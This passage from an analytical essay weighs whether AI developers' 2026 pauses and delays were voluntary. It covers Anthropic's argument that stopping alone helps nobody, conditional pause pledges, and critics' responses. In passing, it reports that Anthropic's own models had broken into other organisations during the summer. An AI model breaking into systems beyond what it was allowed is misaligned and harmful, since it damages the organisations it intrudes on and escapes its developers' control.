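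This is still weak evidence, and a small change to the list weakens it further. If Google's decision to keep LaMDA private counts as unprompted restraint, a match at least this close would arise by chance about one time in six. If Meta decided on its delay before the hacking incident, it would do so about one time in four. Anthropic said that no incident caused the November delay, but the delay is hard to separate from the events of the summer, when Anthropic's own models had broken into other organisations and it began reviewing its security.

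No law directly required any of the eight. The American government did impose one stop itself, restricting Fable 5 for 19 days in June, which was longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. This makes it harder for companies to abandon their frameworks altogether, but they can still weaken much of what they promise in them.

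### If one company stops

Anthropic defends version 3.0 of its policy mainly by arguing that a careful developer helps nobody if it stops alone. Less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit" (quoted from the policy by Williams and Freund). Amodei makes the same argument about authoritarian states.

The strength of this defence depends on who would take the lead. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay would not put China ahead. It might put OpenAI ahead, but OpenAI's safety practices received only slightly lower grades than Anthropic's. Losing the lead to a company nearly as careful does much less harm than losing it to one that hardly tests its models, and Anthropic would have to fall behind several rivals before xAI was in front.

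Experience in 2026 also suggests that a developer can pause briefly without ruinous results. Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months and, on Zvi's account, had the best model again by October. OpenAI stopped training twice, scrapped a release and was still launching a stronger model in November. But these delays were short and had a planned or likely end. The pause that Anthropic once promised could have lasted for years if adequate safeguards proved impossible, and a developer would probably become uncompetitive in that time. The risk of falling behind is therefore a much better argument against an open-ended pause than against a delay of a few months.

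Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real. But they argue that a company that stopped and gave up revenue would send a signal governments might believe, and that a company that thinks only rules for everyone can work should campaign harder for them. In early 2026, they thought Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for. Amodei's November outline for legislation, which would let regulators block training as well as releases, addresses much of that complaint.

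Developers have also supported a wider slowdown only on the condition that their rivals join it. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each proposal would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on the same terms, which outsiders could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause or who would decide. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's version a pledge that the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

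A sincere conditional promise is hard to tell apart from one made by someone who expects the condition to fail. Anthropic's delay in November was more informative because Anthropic did not wait for anyone else. Hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. As UA.News describes it, their statement was a policy proposal, not a matching delay.

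Zvi suggests testing how much the argument about rivals matters to Amodei by asking whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country joined it. If he said yes, the obstacle to a pause would be less careful competitors, and a treaty that bound them would remove it. Zvi presumes he would say no, because Amodei also argues that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. In that case Anthropic would keep building even without rivals to fear, and its case for building would depend on whether Amodei is right that AI can be built safely.
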